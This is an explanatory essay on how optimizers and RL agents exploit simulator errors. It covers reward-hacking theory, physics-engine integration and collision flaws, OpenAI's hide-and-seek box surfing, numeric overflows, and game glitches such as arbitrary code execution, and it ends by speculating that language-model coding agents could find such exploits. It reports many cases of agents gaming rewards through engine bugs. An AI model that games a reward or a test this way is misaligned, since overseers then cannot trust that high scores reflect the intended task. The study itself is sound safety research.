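An example adapted from one of the paper's proofs shows how little error this takes. A robot earns one point for every step on which it is upright, and each point counts 1 percent less than the one before. A robot that never falls earns 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. The real robot never falls with gait A, but with gait B it has a 1 percent chance of falling at every step and earns 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50 points, on average. The simulator swaps the two gaits, so the simulated robot never falls with gait B and has a 1 percent chance of falling at every step with gait A.

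| | Real robot | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Gait A | 100 | 50 |
| Gait B | 50 | 100 |

An optimizer using this simulator picks gait B and loses half the achievable score, although no prediction is wrong by more than one percentage point.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that such reversals are almost unavoidable when the set of policies is large. Suppose a designer can adjust a robot's speed and step length. The real robot gains 3 points for each unit of speed and 1 for each unit of step length, while the simulated robot gains 1 point for each unit of either. Adding one unit of speed and removing two of step length then raises the real score by a point and lowers the simulated score by a point. A change like this exists unless the direction that raises the score fastest is exactly the same in reality and in the simulator. If that direction is the same at every policy in some region, however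 small, the proof shows that the real and simulated scores must rank all policies identically.

The theorem covers systems with finitely many states and actions. It requires a policy set that includes some policy and every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. On such a set, any two models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The result still holds if we consider only good policies or only almost deterministic ones, because the set of all policies within a fixed distance of the best one is large enough, as is the set of almost deterministic policies.

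Some simulator errors do no harm because they don't change how policies rank. Dann and colleagues imagine a room where a television shows static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the picture badly but can still give every policy the correct value.

### The link to reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues had earlier defined reward hacking in the same way, with the world fixed and the reward varying. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot earns one point per room it cleans, while the owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3. The robot scores higher for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen alone, but the owner would prefer the kitchen. If the kitchen were worth only 2, counting rooms would never reverse the owner's ranking.

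Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that whenever a wrong transition model reverses the ranking of two policies, a wrong reward can produce the same reversal under the true physics. This may be one reason why Dharna and colleagues found the border between reward flaws and engine exploits fuzzy. Some reversals caused by a wrong reward, however, can't be reproduced by changing the physics. For example, if one reward gives points for pressing a red button in any situation and another gives points for pressing a blue one, they rank always pressing red and always pressing blue in opposite orders, but no change to the physics can alter either policy's score under either reward.

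The two problems also differ when there are only finitely many policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that for any true reward, some imperfect but useful reward never reverses the ranking, provided the policies are varied enough (a condition that Bhamidipaty and colleagues tightened slightly). Transition models have no such guarantee. In the counterexample, one policy earns the reward at every step whatever the physics, one never earns it, and a third earns it some of the time. Every possible model ranks these three in the same order, so nobody can exploit any of the models. The guarantee still fails, because it requires a model whose ranking differs from the true one without reversing it, and here no model's ranking differs at all. The two gaits are a better warning that a short list of policies is not necessarily safe, because the simulator reverses their order.

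### The safe horizon

Small reversals may not matter, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a version with a tolerance *ε*. Two models are *ε*-exploitable if they rank a pair of policies in opposite orders and the difference between the policies is more than *ε* in each model. How large such a disagreement can get depends on how far ahead rewards count. If each reward counts *γ* times as much as the one before, the effective horizon is 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 100 steps for the walking robot.

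Let *δ* be the largest difference between the two models' predictions for a single step, measured as the difference in the probability they give to any set of next states. For rewards between 0 and 1, the models can't be *ε*-exploitable as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

*H* = ½ [(1 + *ε*) + √((1 − *ε*)² + 4*ε*/*δ*)]

With an error of 1 percent and a tolerance of one point, *H* is 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.01 percent extends *H* only to 101 steps. The two gaits reach the formula's limit exactly, so no tighter limit holds in general. If the rewards counted over 10 steps instead of 100, the worse gait would earn 9.2 points out of 10, and choosing it would lose 8 percent of the score instead of half.

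For many games and physics engines, the guarantee offers little. The measure *δ* is the largest error in any situation, and it depends only on whether the predicted states are the same, not how close they are. If a simulator and its reference system are both deterministic, a one-millimetre error in a single situation makes *δ* equal to 1. The safe horizon then falls to 1 + *ε*, which is two steps when the tolerance *ε* is one point.

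Typical losses can be much smaller than the worst case. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared the bound with the actual disagreement in two exploitable pairs of small models at an effective horizon of 10. The bounds were 8.8 and 8.5 points, and the actual disagreements were 0.7 and 4.4.

The theorems also don't show that an optimizer will find a reversed pair. A simulator may rank two terrible policies in the wrong order and still rank the best policy first. Some reversals are harmless because the simulator underrates a good policy, which an optimizer is then unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", and they count five of the nine flawed rewards tested by Pan and colleagues as leading to hacking. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose that reward hacking has occurred when the optimized policy earns less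 true reward than a baseline policy, such as ordinary human driving. Applied to simulators, this definition would exclude reversals that do no damage, but using it would require measuring both policies' performance in the reference system.

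## Errors in movement and collision

A typical physics engine has four stages at every time step. It adds up the forces on each object, uses them to update the object's speed and position, checks for overlapping objects, and pushes them apart. Every stage involves shortcuts, and players and learning algorithms have exploited errors in all four.

Objects in an engine can move in impossible ways because nothing has to exert the forces on them. A real person can only speed up by pushing against something, such as the ground, but in an engine, a force is just a number that the program adds to an object's motion. This lets Mario change direction in mid-air, which makes his jumps much easier to control. Such forces can also have consequences that nobody planned. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, agents learned to use one to ride around on boxes.

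### Energy from the time step

Once the engine has the forces, it has to advance time. The simplest method, explicit Euler, treats speed and acceleration as constant for the whole step. For an object at position *x* with speed *v* and acceleration *a*, a step of length *h* gives

new *x* = *x* + *h v*

new *v* = *v* + *h a*

Consider a weight on a frictionless spring. The spring pulls it back with acceleration −*ω*²*x*, where *ω* measures how fast the weight oscillates, and its energy per kilogram is ½(*v*² + *ω*²*x*²). Putting the new position and speed into that formula gives

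new energy = [1 + (*ωh*)²] × old energy

A real frictionless spring would keep its energy forever. With *ω* = 10 per second (about 1.6 swings a second) and a step of 0.01 seconds, the simulated spring's energy grows by 1 percent at every step. Over the 100 steps in a second, it nearly triples (1.01^100 is about 2.7). After ten seconds, it is about 21,000 times its starting value.

Fast motion makes the error much worse. If *ω* doubles to 20 per second, the energy grows about 50-fold in a second instead of 2.7-fold. This helps explain Karl Sims's twitching swimmers. Lehman and colleagues report that his simulator first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion but not for fast twitches. For a given joint stiffness, a lighter part oscillates faster, so twitching small parts would have exploited the error best.

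Taking smaller steps reduces the error, but slowly. With steps a tenth as long, the spring still gains about 11 percent per second, for ten times the computing work. A better remedy is to update the speed first and then move the object at its new speed. This method, semi-implicit Euler, takes no more computing work than the explicit version. If the spring starts stretched and at rest, its energy rises and falls but stays within about 5 percent of the starting value, however long the simulation runs. The energy still grows without limit if the steps are so long that *ωh* exceeds 2.

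Implicit Euler uses the force at the end of the step instead of the beginning. Since that force depends on a position the engine hasn't computed yet, the engine has to solve an equation at every step. Each step divides the spring's energy by 1 + (*ωh*)², so the energy can never grow.

| Method | Steps per second | Energy after one second (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 100 | 2.70 |
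| Explicit Euler | 1,000 | 1.11 |
| Semi-implicit Euler | 100 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Implicit Euler | 100 | 0.37 |

Simulation errors that remove energy are safer than errors that add it, but an optimizer can still exploit them. For example, a robot rewarded for standing still would have an easier task in a simulator that damps every wobble.

### Walls that an object can skip

After moving the objects, a simple engine looks for overlaps only where the objects have ended up, and ignores the path they took. An object can therefore pass through a wall if it moves further in one step than the wall's thickness *w* plus its own width *s*:

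*v h* > *w* + *s*

A ball 10 centimetres wide has to move more than 15 centimetres in one step to skip a wall 5 centimetres thick. At 60 steps per second, that takes a speed of more than 9 metres per second, which a good sprinter can reach. Whether the ball gets through also depends on where it is when the step begins. At 18 metres per second, it covers 30 centimetres per step and skips the wall from half the possible starting positions. A tool-assisted speedrunner can adjust the run-up so that the character begins the step in one of those positions.

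Programmers can prevent objects from passing through walls by making the walls thicker, limiting how fast anything moves, splitting each time step into smaller ones, or checking the whole path between the old and new positions, which takes more computation.

Super Mario 64, released in 1996, uses two of these protections. It moves Mario in four smaller steps per frame and checks for walls after each one. It also caps his forward speed at 48 units per frame when he starts a long jump, a low leap that multiplies that speed by 1.5. However, Mario can start a long jump while sliding backwards, when his forward speed is negative. A negative speed never exceeds 48, so the cap doesn't apply, and each jump multiplies his backward speed by 1.5.

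To use this backward long jump, players find a staircase or a low ceiling where Mario lands almost as soon as he takes off, and press the jump button rapidly. If he starts at 16 units per frame and loses no speed between jumps, he reaches 410 units per frame after eight jumps and 923 after ten. For wall checks, the game treats Mario as about 100 units wide and the walls as having no thickness. By the formula above, he can start to skip walls when each of the four smaller steps is longer than 100 units. This requires a speed above 400 units per frame, which he reaches on the eighth jump.

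In Super Mario 64, speedrunners use the backward long jump to get past locked doors and up a staircase that never ends for players with too few stars, so they can finish the game without collecting any of its 120 stars. At still higher speeds, the numbers the game uses to look up walls and floors overflow and wrap around. Nintendo removed the trick from the game's 1997 Japanese re-release.

In a 2018 OpenAI contest in which agents learned to play Sonic the Hedgehog, one agent also glitched through walls in the game's water zones to finish sooner, according to Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating*. The article describes the goal both as increasing the score and as moving right. With either goal, this was an engine exploit, because walls that worked as intended would have stopped the agent. Kotaku doesn't explain how the agent got through, so it may have skipped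 the walls or entered them and come out on the other side.

### Pushing objects apart

Objects rarely arrive exactly at a surface at the end of a time step, so engines have to tolerate some overlap and then correct it. The correction can push an object in the wrong direction or too hard.

When an object overlaps a wall, many engines push it out by the shortest route. If the 10-centimetre ball starts a step touching the near side of the wall and moves more than 7.5 centimetres, its centre passes the middle of the wall, and the shortest way out is on the far side. The engine then pushes the ball out on that side, so the ball gets through at just over half the speed it would need to skip the wall.

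Super Mario Bros. has a collision error that speedrunners call a wall clip. To save time, the game checks only a few points on Mario's body against the blocks around him. When a point on one side is inside a block, the game pushes him the other way, a pixel at a time. If he enters a wall at the right height and position, the game detects only the point on his left. It then pushes him right, deeper into the wall, until he comes out on the far side.

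In September 2018, the speedrunner Kosmic used a wall clip in World 1-2 to reach that level's warp zone sooner, in a run that set a world record. Clips don't always save time, because the game moves on to the next level only at intervals of 21 frames, or about 0.35 seconds. A clip that saves ten frames helps only if it lets the player finish the level in time for an earlier interval. The fastest human run without glitches is about 8.4 seconds slower than the fastest with them, although several other glitches also contribute to that difference.

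The wall-climbing robots in NERO are the closest machine counterpart, although Lehman and colleagues don't describe the bug in enough detail to show that the engine was pushing the robots out of the wall. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots learned to walk around walls.

An excessive push gives an object energy it should not have. Suppose a foot falls towards the ground at speed *v*, and the engine pushes it back like a spring with oscillation rate *ω*. If the engine uses a time step of *h*, a foot just above the ground at one step can be as much as *vh* below it at the next, having met no resistance. The engine then pushes back as if the foot had compressed the spring. This adds at most ½*ω*²(*vh*)² of energy per kilogram to the ½*v*² that the foot already had, which is an increase of up to (*ωh*)² times the original energy. With *ω* = 100 per second and a step of 0.001 seconds,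 the foot gains at most 1 percent. With a step of 0.01 seconds, its energy can double.

Simulated soft robots evolved by Nick Cheney and colleagues gained energy in a similar way, and their small size also lengthened the time step. The robots were made of small cells. To save computing time, the simulator estimated how finely it needed to simulate each robot, and used longer steps for those with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, the engine pushed them back up, and the resulting vibration moved the robots quickly across the floor. The researchers responded by increasing the damping at the ground, raising the minimum body size and changing how the simulator set the time step, as Lehman and colleagues describe.

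Sims's creatures exploited errors in collisions between their own body parts. Some grew paddle-like appendages and moved by hitting themselves with them. This can't work in reality, because the paddle pushes back on the arm that swings it. When Sims selected for jumping, creatures evolved to bring the corners of two body parts together, which triggered an error that threw them into the air. Sims fixed these bugs, and later creatures evolved many ways of moving that didn't violate physics.

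### Soft contacts in MuJoCo

MuJoCo, a physics engine that many robotics researchers use, deliberately allows some overlap between objects in contact. Perfectly hard contacts are difficult to compute because the force between two objects can change abruptly when they touch, and the forces may have no unique solution when there are several contacts at once. MuJoCo softens the contacts so that its equations have a single solution that a computer can find quickly.

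Let *p* be how deeply an object has sunk into a surface, *v* how fast it is still sinking, and *a*(free) the acceleration into the surface that it would have without the contact. In the simplest case, with a single contact, MuJoCo gives the object the acceleration

*a* = (1 − *d*) *a*(free) + *d* (−*b v* − *k p*)

The last part acts like a spring of stiffness *k* with damping *b*. The number *d* sets how strongly the contact overrides the object's free motion. It is always less than 1, so no contact is perfectly hard. When the object comes to rest, *a* and *v* are zero, which leaves

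*p* = (1 − *d*) *a*(free) / (*d k*)

At MuJoCo's default settings, an object resting under its own weight sinks less than half a millimetre into the surface, which rarely matters. But the depth grows with the force. With the default values for deeper contacts, about 0.95 for *d* and 2,600 for *k*, an object pressed into the surface with 100 times its weight sinks about 2 centimetres. That is nearly halfway through a 5-centimetre wall, and past halfway the shortest way out is on the far side.

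### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents exploited both how MuJoCo simulates contacts and how the researchers had applied forces. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) investigated whether competition alone would lead agents to use tools. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps, in an arena with randomly placed walls and rooms. An agent could push itself in any direction along the floor, turn, grab a nearby object, or lock an object in place so the other team couldn't move it.

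Each game lasted 240 time steps. The seekers couldn't move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders received +1 for each step when they were all out of sight and −1 for each step when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The agents received no reward for touching boxes or ramps. They learned by playing against each other, using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

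At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes and locking them in place. Another 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to push a ramp against a shelter and jump in. After 10 million more, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. In a separate measurement of the default set-up, the agents reached this stage after 132 million games, or 31.7 billion time steps, which took 34 hours.

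The researchers expected the agents to stop developing new strategies there. But after 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. "We were not expecting that to happen," Bowen Baker said in Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. After 458 million games, the hiders had learned to lock the boxes as well.

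A person standing on a box can't move it across the floor by pulling on it, because their feet push it backwards as hard as their hands pull it forwards. The agents could, because the move action applied a force to them whether or not they were on the ground. A seeker on top of a box could grab it and push itself forwards, and the box moved with it. Dharna and colleagues call this a bug in the physics simulator, while Baker and colleagues describe it as an inaccuracy in the design of the environment. The second description seems more accurate, because MuJoCo correctly computed the effects of a force that the environment should not have applied.

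The agents also found errors in how the simulator handled contact between objects. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the arena at a certain angle so that it went through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. Seekers learned that running at a wall with a ramp at a certain angle launched them upwards, according to OpenAI's captions, which Packt Hub reproduced. Quanta Magazine wrote that the simulator prevented impossibilities such as agents walking through walls, but it didn't stop hiders from forcing ramps through them. OpenAI doesn't say exactly how the contacts failed, but both tricks fit the general pattern in which an object sinks into a surface and the engine pushes it out too hard or in the wrong direction.

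Accounts differ on how often hiders ran away forever in the early version without an outer boundary. OpenAI says in a caption that it happened "in rare cases", while Dharna and colleagues write that it meant the hiders always won. The researchers enclosed the arena and also penalized agents 10 points for straying too far outside an 18-metre square. In a simpler version of the game, they also penalized agents for taking objects out of the arena. This removes the incentive to force a ramp through the wall but does not fix the contact error.

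The researchers left box surfing in the game and counted it as one of six stages of strategy. The hiders learned to defend against it by locking the boxes, but this worked only partly. Their reward kept falling after they discovered the defence, probably because one or two hiders often didn't have time to lock every box.

Box surfing appeared only in the more varied arenas. In the least varied one, which had no walls and a fixed layout, the agents never got past building shelters or using boxes as shields. All the arenas shared the same rule for applying forces, so agents could exploit the error however much the layout changed. The varied layouts apparently helped them become skilled enough to benefit from it.

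The surfing seekers also show that a simulator can seem sound for a long time. If the researchers had stopped when they thought the agents had run out of ideas, they would have seen more than 100 million games without any agent riding a box.

### The tumbling half-cheetah

Half-Cheetah, the simulated runner whose cartwheel broke its simulator, is a two-dimensional figure with one front leg and one back leg. Its reward depends mainly on forward speed, and nothing requires it to stay on its feet.

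In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) produced the tumble with a planner that first learns to predict the runner's motion from recorded attempts. At each step, the planner uses its predictions to compare many sequences of actions, then carries out the most promising one in MuJoCo. Experts usually choose the dozens of settings in such planners by hand, including how far ahead to plan. The researchers instead used a second search to choose them based on the runner's recent scores.

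The automatic search beat the experts' settings by a wide margin, and some scores reached the tens of thousands over 1,000 steps. Half-Cheetah gives roughly one point per step for each metre per second of forward speed, so 30,000 points would mean an average of about 30 metres per second, close to the top speed of a real cheetah. Zhang and colleagues report that at some point the runner triggered a bug in MuJoCo that produced numbers too large for the computer to store.

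Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers, cites the result in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* as an example of an AI exploiting a simulator. The evidence for this is weaker than in the other cases, because the paper reports that the runner triggered the overflow but not that the overflow raised its score. The tumbling might have scored just as well if MuJoCo had handled the large numbers correctly. The gait may still have gained energy from errors in the contacts or the time steps, and running the same actions with much smaller steps could test this. If the figure still moved as fast, the tumbling would reflect a flaw in the reward, assuming the goal was to make the figure run.

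### Why engines accept these errors

Accurate physics takes a lot of computing time. *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets* reports that simulating physics used more than 95 percent of the processing time in Sims's project, even though he had a powerful parallel computer. Training multiplies the computing time. If physics took up most of the 34 hours that the hide-and-seek agents needed to learn to lock away ramps, halving the time step would have added more than a day. Older consoles had even less processing time available. The Nintendo Entertainment System has about 30,000 processor cycles per frame for movement, enemies, sound and everything else, so checking only a few points on Mario's body is a sensible way to save time.

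Engines also have to keep running when something goes wrong. A character stuck inside a wall can ruin a game, so it's better to push the character out quickly, even if the character occasionally comes out on the wrong side. Implicit methods and soft contacts similarly introduce small, constant errors to prevent the simulation from occasionally becoming unstable.

Realism may not be the goal in games. Players want to steer in mid-air and stop quickly, and few would enjoy a Mario game with realistic physics. Most will never notice that a speed limit works in only one direction.

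Such errors matter much more when an optimizer is searching for high scores. In *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) warned that evolving creatures would inevitably discover and exploit any bug that leaked energy, even rounding errors. "Inevitably" is too strong, since a search can miss a glitch, but a researcher who adopts an engine built for games inherits compromises its makers chose for human players. Researchers later rebuilt Sims's experiment on ordinary PCs with ready-made physics engines, and warned of the engines' deficiencies in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*.

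## Errors in number storage and program memory

A game stores its state as numbers in memory, including some that control the program itself, such as the number of the next level to load. Each number has a fixed amount of space, which limits its range. A byte can hold a whole number from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 causes an overflow, which resets the byte to 0 because it has no room for another binary digit.

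Most game code doesn't check that the numbers it stores make sense, because they stay within the expected range in ordinary play. But an optimizer can gain an advantage by pushing a number out of its range, or by making the program use a number meant for something else.

### Numbers that wrap around

Super Mario 64 stores Mario's position as floating-point numbers, which can be very large and include fractions. To find the floor beneath him or the ceiling above him, however, the game converts each coordinate to a 16-bit whole number, which can only run from −32,768 to 32,767. Anything outside that range wraps around. For a coordinate *x*, ignoring any fraction, the game uses

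((*x* + 32,768) mod 65,536) − 32,768

where "mod 65,536" means the remainder after dividing by 65,536. If *x* is 40,000, the sum is 72,768, the remainder is 7,232 and the result is −25,536. Ukikipedia, a wiki about the game's mechanics, uses the same example.

Levels extend at most 8,192 units from the centre, according to Super Mario 64 Source's *surface_collision.h File Reference*, so the game finds no floor at −25,536. If Mario goes further, he reaches an invisible copy of the level.

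| Mario's coordinate | Coordinate used to find the floor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | The real level |
| 40,000 | −25,536 | No floor |
| 66,536 | 1,000 | The same floor as at 1,000 |
| 132,072 | 1,000 | The same floor again |

The floors and ceilings repeat every 65,536 units in each direction, and players call the copies parallel universes. Walls and objects don't repeat, because the game checks them against the original floating-point position.

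The copies are hard to reach because they cover at most a sixteenth of the ground. The game also splits each frame of Mario's movement into four steps and cuts the movement short if any step would end where there is no floor. To land on a copy every time, he has to move about 65,536 units per step, or 262,144 per frame. Starting at 16 units per frame, a player would need 24 backward long jumps in a row to reach that speed, even if Mario lost no speed between jumps. A player who aims slightly off an exact multiple of 65,536 units can then travel to a copy and return to a different part of the real level without crossing the space between.

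The trick can crash an original Nintendo 64. While Mario walks, the game multiplies his speed by 16,384 to calculate how far he should lean, then converts the result to a 32-bit whole number. That conversion fails at speeds above about 131,000, half the speed the trick requires. Most emulators don't reproduce the crash, but the makers of a tool-assisted run on TASVideos spent extra time on precautions so that their inputs would also work on a real console.

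In 1997, Robert Feldt's evolutionary search exploited an overflow in an engineering simulation. Feldt was evolving a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. A plane's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the controller adjusts the pressure on the drums to stop the plane quickly without putting too much strain on it, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but the search produced nearly perfect solutions almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

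Lehman and colleagues explain that these controllers created a force too large for the program to store. The number sometimes rolled over to zero, and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing. For example, if the program had used 16-bit numbers with no negative values, it would have recorded a force of 65,536 as 0 and one of 66,000 as 464. This was an engine exploit, because low strain was a sensible goal and correct arithmetic would have given these controllers a very poor score. Feldt later proposed using evolution deliberately to find software bugs.

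Overflow can also discourage good play. The score in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge rolls over when it passes a million. According to *First return, then explore* (2020), the software that trained agents on the game counted this as a reward of minus one million, so an agent would have learned to stop just short of the rollover. No earlier agent had scored high enough to trigger the bug. After the researchers fixed it, their algorithm substantially beat the human record of 1.2 million.

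### Wrong warps

When a player walks through a door, the game looks up a number that identifies the destination. A wrong warp makes the game look up the wrong number, so the player arrives somewhere the door doesn't lead.

The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time, released in 1998, keeps its destinations in one list. A place can have several consecutive entries, with versions for the hero as a child or an adult, for day or night, and for scenes that play on arrival. To choose one, the game takes the number of the place's first entry and adds an offset for the required version.

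After beating the boss of the first dungeon, the player normally steps into a beam of blue light, which sets an offset for the scene that follows. In the glitch called Ganondoor, the player steps into the light but leaves through a door before the warp finishes, so the game adds the light's offset to the door's number. For example, if the door's number is 100, its destination has entries 100 to 103, and the light adds 5, the game loads entry 105, which belongs to another place. With the game's actual numbers, the player arrives in the last dungeon, the castle of the villain Ganon.

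Each number is valid on its own, but combining them causes the error. The designers apparently assumed that nobody could start one exit and finish another. In 2012, the speedrunner Zfg became the first to set a record with Ganondoor, finishing the game in 34 minutes and 59 seconds, almost 12 minutes faster than the previous record. By April of that year, players could finish it in under 25 minutes.

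### Running the player's own program

A wrong warp runs only code that the game's makers wrote, but arbitrary code execution lets a player run new code on an unmodified console. This works because instructions are stored in memory as numbers, and many older consoles don't separate them from other data. The processor keeps the address of its next instruction and executes whatever is stored there.

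In Super Mario World, a 1990 Super Nintendo game, the player can use ordinary actions to put chosen numbers into memory. The game stores an object's horizontal position within a screen as a number from 0 to 255, so leaving an object at position 76 writes a 76. If the console's processor reads that 76 as an instruction, it jumps to the address given by the next two numbers. The player can also write numbers by pressing buttons, because the game stores those presses in memory.

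The player then has to make the processor run those numbers as instructions. The game keeps a list of addresses for the routines that control each type of object, and looks up the right one by the object's type number. A series of glitches can create an object whose type number is beyond the end of the list. The game then reads past the end, finds an unrelated number and treats it as the address of a routine to run. If the player has prepared memory correctly, this leads the processor to the player's numbers, and it runs them.

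The first program can be very short because it only has to store further button presses in memory and then jump to them. The player can then enter a much longer program through the controllers.

A team demonstrated this in January 2014 at Awesome Games Done Quick, a charity speedrunning event. Their device, TASBot, fed a prepared tool-assisted run of Super Mario World into a real console. The run got the console to execute the team's code, which turned the game into versions of Pong and Snake. At the following year's event, the team used the same exploit to load a copy of Super Mario Bros. into the game and play it.

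In 2015, the speedrunner SethBling used a simpler version by hand to reach the closing credits in just under six minutes. This credits warp needs far less new code than Pong, because the credits are already on the cartridge and the player's code only has to start them. The preparation still has to be exact, since an object one pixel out of place changes the number written. In 2016, he entered the code for a small version of Flappy Bird by hand.

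Ocarina of Time players later found that the name of a saved file was a more convenient place to write code. The game stores the name as numbers, and a glitch makes the processor run those numbers as instructions. By January 2020, speedrunners were using this technique to reach the credits in under 13 minutes. Zfg also used it to fill a village with Star Fox 64 spaceships, which the developers had used for testing and left in the game's code.

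### The Q*bert bug

The million-point Q*bert trick may also involve writing past the end of a list. In *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter used an evolution strategy to train three players for the Atari 2600 version, then tested each in 30 games. Training each player took ten hours on 400 processors, with 798 altered copies of a neural network in every generation.

| Training run | Average score |
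|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 |
| Second | 16,673 |
| Third | 5,137 |

The best player triggered the bug in only eight of its 30 games and scored poorly in the other 22. Eight scores of about 975,000 and 22 of about 4,000 would give the reported average. The network was the same in every game, but each game began with a random delay of up to 30 actions, which was enough to disrupt the trick. Players also took a long time to learn to trigger the bug. At an earlier checkpoint, none averaged more than 8,000.

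The same method found a second way to score indefinitely. The player waits until Coily, the snake chasing it, is on the next square, then jumps off the pyramid. Coily follows and dies, which earns points. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player loses a life but earns enough points for a new one, but Lehman and colleagues write that the game doesn't count the jump as a lost life because of a known bug. The second explanation seems more likely, because the Atari Compendium, a catalogue of glitches, lists a similar trick on the other side of the pyramid that doesn't cost a life.

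Warren Davis, who designed and programmed the original Q\*bert arcade game, said the blinking of the platforms "certainly doesn't look right", according to Knight in *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug*. Davis couldn't say much about the Atari version, which was a separate program, and doubted that the arcade game would behave the same way.

The bug also works on a real console, though some players suspected that the emulator was at fault. In the AtariAge forum thread *Qbert infinite points* (mckafka99, 2018), a player reported reproducing it within a month of the news. To trigger it, the player has to follow the agent's moves, pause for a split second when the level ends, and then jump. According to the Atari Compendium, if the player doesn't pause, a red Coily appears and the next level starts normally.

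Another player in the thread recognized the bug from years before. It had sometimes appeared when he moved the joystick during the end-of-level bonus, always with Coily on the board, but he never noticed the extra points. Lehman and colleagues call the bug previously unknown, but it seems that only its value for scoring was unknown.

Nobody has confirmed the cause, but in 2020 a poster named ChildOfCv suggested one in another thread, *AI beats Qbert in all new way* (LS650, 2018). The game stores the horizontal positions of falling objects in a list, with one entry per row, and the bonus timer comes directly after the list in memory. A separate bug sometimes makes Coily move two squares at once. If this takes him from the fifth row to a seventh, which doesn't exist, the game writes his position over the timer. The timer then never reaches zero, so the level never ends. ChildOfCv hadn't tested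 the theory by watching the memory, but it fits the report that Coily was always on the board.

### The reappearing key in Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a maze of rooms, collecting keys and treasure. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, trained an agent to play the game using one recording that scored 71,500 points. The agent scored 74,500, mostly by picking up more diamonds. About four and a half minutes into its game, a key it had already taken reappeared, which let it take a different route from the demonstration.

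The project's code page, GitHub's *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration*, describes this as exploiting "a flaw in the emulator", but the paper calls it a feature of the game that the researchers hadn't known about. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, agree that it isn't a bug and point out that some levels can't be finished without waiting for the first room's key to return. The agent therefore didn't exploit the engine, although the researchers first thought it had.

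Other agents have found real bugs in the same game. One, which players already knew about, makes it possible to stay in a treasure room and collect 1,000 points at a time indefinitely. An algorithm described in *Go-Explore* (2019) solved the first level in 57 runs, and in 51 of those its highest-scoring game used this bug. An agent in *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezumas Revenge* (2018) sometimes exploited an unreported bug, scoring up to 804,900 points.

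Mhammedi and Cohan found another bug with their own search program. If the player jumps left from a rope and touches the platform where a skull rolls back and forth, the game takes away a key and awards points, as though the player had used it. The player can repeat this forever because the first key keeps returning, which is a feature that Salimans and Chen's team had mistaken for a bug.

### Why people have gone further than trained agents

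Every bug that agents exploited in these two games starts producing reward soon after the agent triggers it. The Q*bert agent was already learning to finish the first level, and it began scoring points once it kept moving. Arbitrary code execution usually produces no reward until the final step. Placing an object at the exact position needed for an instruction doesn't raise the score, and a small mistake later often crashes the game.

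Salimans and Chen show how quickly such sequences become impractical to find by chance. In their example, an agent walks along a cliff and chooses between two actions at each of *N* steps. One action moves it forward, the other makes it fall and start again, and it earns a reward only by reaching the end. An agent acting at random needs about 2^*N* steps to succeed once, or about a billion when *N* is 30. In Montezuma's Revenge, where reaching the first key requires climbing ladders and jumping over a skull, random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

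They started the agent near the end of the recorded game and moved the starting point back as it improved. This reduces the work to roughly *N*², or about 900 steps for the same cliff. The method could probably help an agent learn a known credits warp, but it needs a recording of a successful attempt, so somebody has to discover the warp first.

Mhammedi and Cohan's program can explore without a demonstration and with few rewards. It runs 128 copies of the game from saved states. When a copy fails, the program replaces it with a copy of the survivor that has the highest score or, if scores are tied, the least familiar screen. This makes long sequences easier to find, because the program can save its progress even when it earns no points. But it measures unfamiliarity from the screen image, where a number that will later serve as an instruction may look like an ordinary object in an ordinary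 place.

People can also read the program. Volunteers have turned Super Mario 64's machine code back into readable source code, and the notes for its floor-finding function mention parallel universes. For other games, players use disassembled code, a listing of the processor's instructions. They can find which number starts the credits and which code could write it, then work backwards to the necessary moves. An agent that receives only pictures and a score has to find those moves by trying them, without knowing what it is looking for.

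Coding agents based on language models could remove this disadvantage, since they can read disassembled code, watch memory and write their own search programs. The 2026 results from *SpeedrunBench* don't settle whether they can find such exploits, because its feedback on time and progress does little to help an agent prepare memory for a jump several minutes later. A better test would give an agent the disassembled game and a memory display, and ask it to reach the credits in a game with no known credits warp.

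## Fixed starting conditions and predictable randomness

Most games use a formula to generate the random numbers that decide chance events. The game starts from a stored number called the seed, applies the formula to get the next number, and stores the result for next time. The numbers look random, but anyone who knows the formula and the seed can calculate them in advance.

### Choosing your luck

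A very small generator might multiply the stored number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16:

*x* ← (5*x* + 3) mod 16

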